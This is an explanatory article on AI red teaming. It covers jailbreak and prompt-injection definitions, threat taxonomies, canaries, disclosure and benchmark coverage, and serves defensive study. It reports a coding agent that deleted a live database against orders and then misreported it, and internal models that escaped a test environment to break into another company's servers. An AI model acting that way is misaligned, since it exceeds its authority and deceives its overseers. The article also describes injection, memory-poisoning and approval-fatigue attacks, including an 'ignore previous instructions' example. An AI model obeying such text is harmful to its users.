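# AI red teaming: listing threat classes, testing with canaries and disclosing findings

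## What AI red teaming is and the terms it uses

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses and fix them before they do damage. Testers act as attackers, or as ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort" to find weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Most of this work concerns systems that contain a language model, so understanding it requires a rough idea of how language models operate.

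### Models, systems and agents

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text, rather than by following rules written by hand. Developers gather text from the internet and elsewhere (the training data), and the program goes through it predicting each next word or piece of a word. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the program, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage uses smaller sets of examples and human ratings to make the model more useful and to train it to refuse some requests.

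A model's behaviour comes from data, so a developer cannot learn from the code what it will do with an unfamiliar request, and someone has to try the request. Training can also leave passages of the original text word for word in the model's weights. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes models that reproduced email addresses and phone numbers when a tester supplied the words that came before them.

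A prompt is the text a person types into a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot usually puts its own text before this, called the system prompt, to set out the model's job. NIST's example begins "You are a helpful financial assistant". Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm. Some are trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse. Others are in the software around it, such as a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. The system prompt can also serve as a safeguard. A model together with these parts is called a system, so GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Testers need this distinction because one model can be used in many products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of testing at Microsoft, gives the example of a model that may do little harm in a creative-writing tool but a great deal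 in a program that summarises patient records.

An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions. Software passes the model's output to a tool (a search engine, a calendar, a program that runs code), feeds the result back to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. A plain chatbot that fails produces bad text, but an agent that fails can delete a file or send a payment to the wrong account.

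### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's words and any documents as a single sequence of text, with no separate channel for instructions. NIST traces many security weaknesses in language model applications to this, and compares it to an old database flaw that let text typed into a web form run as a command.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a school might use an AI maths tutor whose system prompt forbids it to give final answers. A pupil asks for the answer to question 4, and the tutor refuses. He then asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud, and the tutor writes the scene with the answer in it. The pupil did this just by typing messages, without breaking into the system. NIST groups this kind of role-play with techniques that exploit the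 conflict between a model's training to follow the user and its training to refuse. Other techniques put the request in a form that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover, such as Morse code or a less common language.

In prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. The page's owner has added white text on a white background telling any AI system to finish with praise for his cookbook, and the assistant includes the praise in its summary. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and also recognises a direct form, in which the user types the overriding instructions. The term "prompt injection" is clearer when it means only the indirect form, because the user is often the victim of that attack, whereas in a jailbreak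 the user is the attacker.

An input can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, because "jailbreak" describes what the input achieves and "prompt injection" describes how it reached the model. The hidden cookbook line was only a prompt injection, since an assistant may praise a cookbook without breaking a safeguard. If the line had caused the assistant to write something it should refuse, it would also have been a jailbreak. If the user pastes the page into the chat without noticing the white letters, it is still prompt injection, because someone else wrote the instruction and the user never meant to give it.

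### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from military exercises. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that they say the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. During the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified computer systems as a real intruder might, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same purpose. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Defense created formal red teams with the wider task of challenging its own side's assumptions.

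So the term reached AI with two senses, imitating an enemy and questioning a plan. The public first saw something narrower than either in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes tasks such as getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET objected that "red teaming" was coming to mean clever prompting, which leaves out threats such as theft of the model or tampering with its training data.

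Majumdar and colleagues complain more broadly that testers look at single models and neglect the people, products and decisions around them, including the decision to use AI at all. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) propose treating AI red teaming as a branch of computer-security red teaming, since a real attacker targets the weakest point of a system whether or not it involves AI. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software. This gap is wide, although papers are an imperfect guide to practice. Microsoft's team, for example, found a conventional server flaw in an AI video product.

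Researchers also disagree about whom testers should imitate. The official US definition, in NIST's *red team*, is a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary, and Sinha and colleagues regard that emulation as the defining feature. This is too narrow for AI, because a chatbot can give dangerous advice to someone in distress who isn't attacking it, and a team that only emulated adversaries would have no reason to test that conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider harmful output probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when someone has worked to get it.

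### What a benchmark or a penetration test does instead

A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of questions. Every model gets the same ones, so models are easy to compare, but the score covers only the harms the benchmark's designers had already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that takes both images and text. It usually refused illegal requests when they were typed, but often complied when the instructions appeared as text in an image. That model would have scored well on a benchmark of only typed requests. Red teamers find such gaps because they can change the attack when the first one fails, but this takes much more human effort. They also learn little from one success about how often the failure will occur. A red team's discovery can become a question in the next benchmark.

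Automation makes red teaming somewhat harder to distinguish from benchmarking. NIST describes a set-up with three models, where one writes attacks, another is the target, and the third judges the target's answers so that the first can improve its next attempt. This is red teaming even though no person writes the attacks, because they adapt to the target. If the testers save the prompts, run them unchanged against a later model and report the share that succeed, they have made a benchmark.

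A penetration test is an attempt to find ways into a computer system. NIST's *penetration testing* lists several definitions, most of which describe assessors trying to get around a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. A penetration tester who examines a bank's chatbot will look for a route to the customer database. An AI red team may look for the same route, but will also record a finding if the chatbot gives an ordinary customer ruinous advice, even when every security feature works as designed.

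A conventional security hole usually works every time someone tries it, and a small code change often closes it. But an AI model's output varies between attempts, so testers have to repeat a prompt many times to learn how likely a failure is. Sinha and colleagues add that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix.

### Who tests, and what they can see

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort testers by their independence from the company that provides the system. First-party testers are the company's own staff. Second-party testers are outsiders under contract to the company, and third-party testers have no contract with it. Longpre and Appel allow for grey areas between these groups.

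*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines several kinds of access a tester can have. Black-box access means that the tester can send inputs and study the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's operation, such as its intermediate reasoning or the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access adds the weights and everything the model computes while producing an answer. The paper uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for access to source code, training data and the company's internal test results.

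A developer's own team can in principle have full access to a model. Outsiders get the access the developer chooses to give, which has mostly been black-box access through an API, an interface for sending queries to a model over the internet. Invited testers may also receive a pre-release version of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and suggests white-box access in certain cases, such as when a model's capabilities have jumped. An independent researcher without an invitation usually has only the public product, and its terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which careful testing can require.

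The phrase "third party" needs care because writers on the leading AI companies often use it for any outside organisation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way in describing two recent engagements. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in which internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators worked on site for six days and could not query the model involved.

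By Longpre and Appel's criteria, invited testers who work on terms agreed with the company are closer to second-party testers. The chief executives of both companies have since promised independent evaluators employee-like access, which will let invited testers see more but won't help researchers who have only the public product.

### From a list of threats to a report

Red teaming involves choosing what to test, establishing what happened and telling someone about it. For example, a shop might train a customer-service chatbot on old letters from its customers. Its testers start from a list of threat classes, which are groups of attacks or failures similar enough to test for together. The list includes leakage of training data and prompt injection, so the testers plan attempts at both. If the list left out leakage, probably no one would look for it.

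Suppose the chatbot produces a name and a phone number. It may have memorised them from a letter, or it may have made up something plausible; NIST warns that models also attach real details to the wrong person. The shop can find out with a canary, a marker planted in data so that its later appearance shows what happened to the data around it. Before training, the shop adds a letter from an invented customer with a random twelve-digit reference number. If the chatbot later completes that number, luck is not a plausible explanation, because a single blind guess has a one in a trillion chance of being right. Researchers can also measure how strongly a model has memorised such a sequence, using a score called exposure. If the canary doesn't appear, that is weaker evidence, because a different prompt might have drawn it out. The shop can put a canary straight into its training data, while an outsider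 can only publish marked text and wait for a developer to collect it.

Who learns of the result depends on the disclosure rules and on who did the testing. A first-party team reports to its own management. An independent researcher must decide whom to tell, and Longpre and Appel find that many tell nobody, or tell one developer and overlook others whose systems share the flaw. This is partly because of legal risk, which a safe harbour (a developer's commitment not to punish or sue testers who follow stated rules) would reduce. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher first reports privately to those who can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed time. The leaked letters concern one shop, which can remove them and retrain its chatbot, but a prompt injection that works on that chatbot may well work on other products that use the same model, whose owners will not know unless somebody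 tells them.

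## How threat classes are defined and listed

A list of threat classes helps testers only if each entry is definite enough to try. "Prompt injection" alone isn't, because it leaves open which product reads the hidden instruction, who wrote it and what damage follows. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore describe every threat with the same set of fields, which they call an ontology:

- The *system* is the model or product under test.
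- The *actor* is the person whom the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user.
- *Tactics* are the stages of an attack, such as gathering information about the target. *Techniques* are the methods for completing a stage, such as a jailbreak. The *procedure* is the exact steps that another tester would need to repeat the attack.
- The *weakness* is whatever in the system makes the attack possible.
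- The *impact* is the result, such as stolen data or harmful text.

### The email assistant, field by field

One example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message and, in hidden text, tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary of his inbox, the link appears in the summary. He may well trust it more there than in an email from a stranger.

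The table compares this threat with a failure that involves no attacker, in which a colleague writes "Please ignore my earlier emails and read only this one". The assistant treats this as an instruction from the user and leaves every other email out of the summary.

| Field | The scammer's email | The colleague's email |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises the user's inbox | The same |
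| Actor | A scammer | An ordinary user and his colleague |
| Tactic | Initial access (getting a first foothold in the system) | None |
| Technique | Prompt injection through an incoming email | None |
| Procedure | Send an email with a hidden instruction to show a link, ask for a summary, look for the link | Send the colleague's email, ask for a summary, check whether other emails are missing |
| Weakness | The model doesn't reliably separate instructions from the text it is summarising | The same |
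| Impact | The user clicks, and the link steals data or installs malware | The user misses his other emails |

When the actor is the colleague, the tactic and technique fields are empty because the colleague isn't attacking anything. The procedure and impact also change, but the weakness stays the same. A filter for malicious links would stop the scammer but not the colleague's accident, while a model that was better at distinguishing instructions from data would help with both. In *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) call the accidental kind "unintentional prompt injection" and include cases where a user's badly worded request overrides the system's instructions.

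Other innocent failures have a different weakness. Suppose a doctor writes "do not take the tablets before the blood test" and the model's summary drops the "not". The actor is again an ordinary user, but the weakness is that the model summarises inaccurately, and the impact could be physical injury. Testing for prompt injection would not find this failure.

Each of these examples is a single case. A threat class groups cases by holding some fields fixed and letting the others vary. "Prompt injection through incoming email" fixes the technique and the weakness, so it includes hidden instructions to show a link, forward a file or praise a cookbook. Fixing too few fields makes one attempt seem to cover a huge class, while fixing too many makes every new wording of an attack a separate class.

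Microsoft's fields don't include a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its "threat snapshot", which describes an agent at the moment an attack reaches its model. The context, *C*, is everything the model reads at that moment. An insertion function puts an attack *a* into the context to make a poisoned context, *C(a)*, and the model *m* produces the output *m(C(a))*. A scoring function then rates from 0 to 1 how nearly the output achieves the attacker's aim. For the email assistant, *C* might hold the system prompt, the user's request and ten ordinary emails. *C(a)* adds the scammer's email, and the score is 1 if the summary shows his link.

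Bazinska and colleagues say that an attacker has exploited the model if *m(C(a))* differs from *m(C)*. This definition is too loose by itself, because a summary of eleven emails will differ from a summary of ten even when the eleventh is harmless. Telling a successful attack from an ordinary change also requires the score.

### Attacks, failure modes and harms

An attack is something a person does to a system. A failure mode is a way the system can go wrong, whether or not anyone attacks it. A harm is damage to a person, an organisation or society. If a scammer steals data by hiding an instruction in text that an assistant is asked to summarise, the attack is the hidden instruction, the failure mode is that the assistant obeys text it should only summarise, and the harm is the theft of data.

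A failure can cause harm without any attack. In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing, and then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* classes this as excessive agency, meaning that the agent exceeded its authority, and notes that no attacker was involved. A list of attacks would omit this event, and although a list of harms could include the lost data, testers could not learn from it what to try.

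Published lists often mix attacks, failure modes and harms. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Microsoft's 2025 list for agents by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, includes prompt injection as a failure mode, although it is an attack. It also includes "parasocial relationships", in which users grow emotionally attached to an agent, and this is closer to a harm. It does list eight effects separately, such as loss of users' trust. A mixed list can still remind testers of things to try, but its entries need different work. A tester can attempt a prompt injection straight away but has to work out what might cause a harm before testing for it.

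### How the main published lists are ordered

NIST's 2025 taxonomy groups attacks on generative AI by the attacker's objective. The four objectives are making the system unavailable, corrupting what it does (integrity violation), extracting private information (privacy compromise) and getting the system to help with something its safeguards forbid (misuse enablement). This grouping suits a developer who knows what she needs to protect but not how someone might attack it.

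MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, arranges attacks by stage in its ATLAS catalogue. ATLAS grew out of a list that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020. Release 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, including reconnaissance, exfiltration (stealing data) and impact. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, found only in ATLAS, are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker gains access to the model, and AI Attack Staging, which includes preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

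One of Microsoft's own operations shows how ordering threats by objective differs from ordering them by stage. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that testers first used prompt injections in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions. They then used a prompt injection in outside material to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Ordering by objective treats the whole operation as one privacy compromise, while ordering by stage splits it into steps, so defenders can ask at each one whether they would have noticed it.

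ATLAS grows quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 release. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a training site for security analysts, lists 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies for release 2026.05, with about 170 techniques and sub-techniques combined. The combined number of techniques and sub-techniques rose by about half in eight months, so a team that says it tested "the ATLAS techniques" also has to say which release it used. Classes can also split. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that in April ATT&CK divided its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which separates avoiding detection from disabling defenses. ATLAS 2026.07 still has the undivided tactic.

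OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, takes a simpler approach with ranked lists of ten entries. The 2025 edition of its list for language model applications starts with prompt injection and ends with unbounded consumption, in which somebody runs up the system's costs or overloads it. Its separate list for agents, published in December 2025, starts with agent goal hijack and ends with rogue agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* calls the entries on the agent list failure modes. The language model list is more mixed, with an attack (prompt injection), a design fault (excessive agency) and a kind of bad output (misinformation). Ten entries are easy to remember, but each covers many cases.

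The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, concerns much larger harms. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. The scammer's email is too small to count as any of the four, but a model that could run such attacks on thousands of organisations by itself might raise the risk of cyber offence.

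| List | Version | Main entries | Where the scammer's email belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | 2025 | 4 attacker objectives for generative AI | Integrity violation, and privacy compromise if the link steals data |
| MITRE ATLAS | 2026.07 | 16 tactics | The technique LLM Prompt Injection, as one step of an attack |
| OWASP, language models | 2025 | 10 risks | Prompt injection |
| OWASP, agents | December 2025 | 10 risks | Agent goal hijack |
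| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | 4 named systemic risks | None |

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) object that lists such as ATLAS and OWASP's leave out harmful content, although attackers combine it with security attacks. For example, one prompt injection might get past a content filter and also extract secret training data. Their framework lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, and separately lists 25 categories of harmful content. Testers still have to connect the techniques to the harms themselves.

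### Two ways of building a list

Testers can build a list before anything has gone wrong by reasoning from the system's design. STRIDE, a method that Microsoft engineers devised for ordinary software in 1999, takes its name from six kinds of threat:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else;
- tampering with data or code;
- repudiation, or denying an action that nobody can then prove;
- information disclosure;
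- denial of service, or making the system unusable;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one shouldn't have.

In STRIDE, the analyst diagrams the parts of the system and the data that passes between them, then asks at each point which of six threats could occur: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service or elevation of privilege. Failure mode and effects analysis comes from reliability engineering and doesn't assume an attacker. The analyst asks how each part could fail and what would follow.

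Bullwinkel and colleagues also derive threat classes from the system, but they recommend starting with possible real-world impacts and working backwards to the ways those impacts could come about. A model's capabilities also determine which classes belong on its list. Larger models can often read base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, so they may obey harmful instructions written that way. Testing a smaller model for this attack is probably a waste of time if it can't read base64.

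The alternative is to collect incidents and test results and group similar ones. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy of fault types, symptoms and root causes from an empirical study of faults in agentic systems.

The two methods give different lists for the same product. Suppose the email assistant can now also keep notes in a memory and forward messages once the user approves. Reasoning from its design, with STRIDE for the first six entries and failure mode analysis for the last, might give this list:

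- Spoofing: the summary presents a forged email from the user's bank as genuine.
- Tampering: text in one email changes the summary of another.
- Repudiation: the assistant forwards a contract, and no record shows whether the user approved it.
- Information disclosure: a note from one user's mail appears in another user's summary.
- Denial of service: an enormous email stops the assistant from summarising the rest.
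- Elevation of privilege: a stranger, who can only send email, gets the assistant to forward the user's files.
- Inaccurate summary: the word "not" disappears from a doctor's instructions.

Known incidents and tests of similar products suggest other entries:

- An email makes the assistant send out private data without any action by the user. Chhabra and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft Copilot in 2025.
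- An email plants a lasting instruction in the assistant's memory, as Bryan and colleagues managed in a test.
- Repeated requests for approval wear the user down until she agrees without reading. Microsoft's testers have used this against other agents.
- The assistant tells anyone who asks which tools it has, which helps an attacker to plan. Microsoft's testers have found this as well.
- The assistant carries on forwarding messages after the user has told it to stop, much as the coding agent ignored the freeze.

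Both lists include a stranger who gets private mail out of the inbox. The design list classifies this as elevation of privilege, and the evidence list adds a route that has worked, which a tester can copy. The missing record and the missing "not" appear only in the design list, and the tired user only in the evidence list. An analyst using STRIDE would probably miss the tired user, because the approval button works as designed. An analyst using failure mode analysis could find her if they counted the user as part of the system.

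Red teams can list threats from a product's design before the product exists, but the design gives little idea of which threats are likely. A list based on past incidents leans towards what people have already tried and chosen to publish. For a new product, it makes sense to start with the design and then use evidence from similar products to decide what to test first.

### How Microsoft's agent taxonomy changed

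Microsoft has published two versions of its list of agent failures, in April 2025 and June 2026, and the second is based more on evidence. Bryan and colleagues describe the first as a failure mode and effects analysis of existing agents and ones they expected in future. Microsoft gave three sources for it: failures that its red team had found in the company's own agents, reviews by teams across the company, and interviews with outside developers.

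The first version sorts 27 failure modes in two ways. Security failures damage the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the system, while safety failures harm users or society, for example by giving one group of users worse service. It also separates novel failures, which occur only in agentic systems, from existing ones that become more serious there. A multi-agent jailbreak counts as novel, unlike an ordinary jailbreak. In the example given, an attacker writes a prompt that looks harmless to filters for known jailbreaks, and the agents turn it into a complete jailbreak as they pass their work along.

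Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which announced the second version, calls the first "largely forward-looking" and gives four reasons for revising it. Open-source agent software had spread quickly, and an audit of one such program, OpenClaw, found 512 vulnerabilities shortly after its launch in January 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, had become common, and 99 numbered vulnerabilities in MCP software became public in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products. Microsoft's red team had also spent twelve months testing agents in use.

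The revision added seven failure modes:

- *Agentic supply chain compromise*: somebody tampers with a plugin, prompt template or tool description that the agent takes from outside. The harmful part can be an ordinary sentence rather than code.
- *Goal hijacking*: instructions that look like part of the task turn the agent towards a different goal, although the attacker hasn't fully taken it over.
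- *Inter-agent trust escalation*: a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions, and the agent that hands out the work doesn't check.
- *Computer use agent visual attack*: an agent that reads the screen follows instructions a person wouldn't notice, such as text too small to read.
- *Session context contamination*: material from early in a session biases the agent's later steps, though no single step sets off a safeguard.
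- *MCP and plugin abuse*: an attacker exploits the way tools connect to the agent, for instance by having one tool server override another that the agent trusts.
- *Capability or architecture disclosure*: the agent reveals details such as its tools, the structure of its system prompt or its rules for asking approval.

These classes overlap. A poisoned tool description on an MCP server is both a supply chain compromise and MCP abuse, and it is also goal hijacking if it changes the agent's goal.

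In the year of testing, Microsoft's red team exploited failures of human approval more consistently than anything else, "at very high frequency". Its methods included flooding the user with approval requests, taking advantage of agents that asked for approval only some of the time, and splitting a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed a review. In several engagements, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone doing more than starting the agent.

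The testers observed prompt injection through outside content and memory poisoning at "high frequency", often together. Session contamination was very effective and hard to detect, because detecting it requires looking at a whole session, which most of the systems couldn't do. Many of the most serious attacks depended on first learning how the system worked, and the testers could often learn this just by asking it.

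Microsoft's announcement gives all these frequencies in words, with no count of engagements, systems or attempts, so "very high" could mean half of the tests or nearly all of them. The wording is enough to rank the failures roughly, with approval failures above prompt injection, but other developers can't compare their own results with Microsoft's. Microsoft also says that the tests falsified some of the first version's predictions, but doesn't name them. Naming any failures that experts expected but testers couldn't produce would help others decide what to leave out.

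### Grades of evidence

MITRE deals with part of this problem by grading each ATLAS technique according to the evidence that it works. MITRE's update of September 2025 defines the grades:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

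In release 2026.07, acquiring an organisation's public AI materials is graded Realized, while acquiring datasets, one of its sub-techniques, is graded only Demonstrated. Searching journals and conference papers for details of a target's AI is graded Feasible. Anyone can read a journal, so the grade doesn't measure difficulty, and it also doesn't measure how often attackers use a technique or how much damage they do with it.

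The grades are useful because writers about AI security often don't distinguish tests from real attacks. CyberDefenders describes the ATLAS case studies as real attacks on real systems, but its first example is a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team. The testers sent a company model enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. This is strong evidence that the method works, but it comes from a demonstration rather than a real attack.

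Some cases are hard to grade. Bryan and colleagues used 30 test emails to study memory poisoning in an email assistant they had built from GPT-4o and widely available agent software. The software was realistic, but the inbox didn't belong to a real user, so the result could count as Feasible or Demonstrated, depending on how strictly one reads "realistic".

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by grade to help set priorities. A company with little time might reasonably begin with Realized techniques, but it shouldn't stop there, because a technique gets that grade only after somebody has been attacked, and victims don't always report attacks.

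### When a case fits two classes

In the memory test, the poisoned email looked like a routine question about missing documentation. One paragraph asked the assistant to remember that, for all future emails about the company's code, it should also "quietly forward" its response to an outside address. The assistant saved this as a fact. When a colleague later sent a harmless email about the code, the assistant found the instruction in its memory and forwarded its reply to the attacker.

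The attack succeeded in four of ten cases and failed in the other six only because the assistant hadn't checked its memory before answering. When the testers changed the system prompt to tell it to check, the success rate rose above 80%. These figures are rough because there were only ten relevant emails, but it makes sense that the attack became more reliable after a change that would normally make the assistant more helpful.

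This case is prompt injection, because the instruction arrived in material the assistant read, and also memory poisoning, because the assistant stored the instruction and acted on it later. Both labels matter for testing. A tester who checked only the reply to the first email could see a polite answer about documentation and miss what came after. To catch the delayed effect, she has to send more emails, perhaps with a canary token (a decoy record with no legitimate use) in the mailbox to show whether anything has leaked. The two threats also have different repairs. Better separation of instructions from data might stop the email from working at all, while requiring a person to approve each new memory would stop the instruction from lasting.

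Mutually exclusive classes are better for counting because each finding is counted once. Suppose a team has ten findings, of which four are only prompt injection, three are only memory poisoning and three are both. With overlapping labels, prompt injection accounts for 70% of the findings and memory poisoning for 60%, which adds up to 130%. If the team instead classifies each finding by how the attack got in, and the three shared findings got in through prompt injection, it counts seven prompt injections and three memory poisonings. These add up to ten, but the memory poisoning count now omits half of the findings that involved it.

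Taxonomies differ in how they treat overlap between categories. Chhabra and colleagues state that their categories are not mutually exclusive, and place each attack by its main distinguishing property. Chang and colleagues number each technique under one objective, but warn that a technique often serves several. MITRE notes that techniques for gaining higher permissions often overlap with techniques for keeping a foothold.

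Bazinska and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by giving each attack two labels. The first describes how the attack reached the model, either directly from the user or indirectly through other text. The second describes what the attacker wanted, with six main options such as data exfiltration and denial of service. This makes twelve combinations, and the poisoned email is an indirect attack for data exfiltration. Neither label records that the instruction stayed in memory, but a tester can use their method to show this by splitting the attack into two snapshots, one when the assistant saves the instruction and one when it obeys.

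Every label needs a written rule, because even people on the same team apply labels differently. In one test by Bullwinkel and colleagues, illegal requests appeared as text in an image, and they record the technique as prompt injection. In another, a tester playing a scammer persuaded a model to help with an automated fraud, and they record the technique as a jailbreak. Both were jailbreaks, because the user was the attacker and the model produced something it should have refused. A count based only on the technique field would miss the image test.

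When planning tests and repairs, a team should give each finding every label that fits, since each label may suggest another test or fix. If the team also wants totals, it can choose one primary label per finding by a rule, such as how the attack got in, and publish that rule with the numbers.

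## How completely a list covers the threats

Coverage is the share of a stated set of threat classes that a test or benchmark exercises. The figure means little unless the tester names the set. If a team tries every threat on the email assistant's seven-entry design list, it covers 100% of that list. The list drawn from incidents and tests has five entries, and only one of them, a stranger getting private mail out of the inbox, is also on the design list. Together the two lists contain eleven different threats, and the same tests cover seven of them, or 64%.

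Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, compares its taxonomy of 185 risk variants with three OWASP lists. The taxonomy covers 8 of the 10 risks for language model applications, 6 of the 10 for agents, and 8 of the 17 entries on a longer list of agent threats. Most of the missing items are risks that a filter reading one message at a time couldn't detect, such as failures that spread from agent to agent. Developers can also measure coverage against their own list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an automated red team by how many of the paper's six threat categories it activates, so the score doesn't measure coverage of threats outside those six.

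Testers can count the entries on a list. Published attacks are harder to count because they are scattered across many papers under inconsistent names. Nobody can count everything attackers could do, though statistical methods can give a partial estimate.

### An audit of six benchmarks

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks, a computer-security company, compared public benchmarks with published attacks. They took 932 papers from a database of research on language model security and used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to extract every named attack that works through a deployed model's inputs. This produced 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers. Merging different names for the same attack left 2,521 attack groups. One method of generating jailbreaks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), had appeared under 29 names in 376 papers.

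Gemini then sorted nearly all the groups into a taxonomy with 507 leaves, its most specific entries. Of these, 401 contain attacks from the papers. The team added the other 106 from security literature or by reasoning about possible threats, such as an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation.

To find gaps, the team placed each leaf in a matrix of four targets and six techniques. The targets correspond to four STRIDE categories, and the team left out spoofing and repudiation as irrelevant to these attacks. The techniques differ in which defence the attacker gets around:

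- *Instructional* attacks override the order of priority among instructions, for example by telling the model to ignore its system prompt.
- *Persuasion* gets around the model's training to refuse, as the pupil did when he asked the maths tutor for a play.
- *Obfuscation* disguises a request so that input filters miss it.
- *Cross-modal* attacks use images or sound where the safeguards expect text.
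- *Indirect injection* exploits a model's failure to separate trusted instructions from outside material.
- *Model internals* attacks interfere with the model's computation or exploit its architecture.

The paper's abstract calls both Service Disruption and Model Internals STRIDE categories, but only Service Disruption corresponds to one (denial of service). Model Internals is a column of techniques, which attackers can use for several targets.

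The team's first two targets are safety bypass, where the model only has to output harmful text, and system hijacking, where it has to do something, such as call a tool or write a file. Writing malware for a user is therefore safety bypass, while running the malware is system hijacking. Defenders need this distinction because a content filter can block text, but preventing an action requires limits on what the model can access.

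The table gives the number of leaves in each cell. H, I and A mark the cells that the benchmarks HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment bypass | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
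| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, fill at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%). HarmBench tests whether 18 attack methods can get harmful output from a model. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide instructions in the material that an agent's tools return. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT fill no additional cells. Iyer and colleagues report that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares none with the other two, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill the same two cells.

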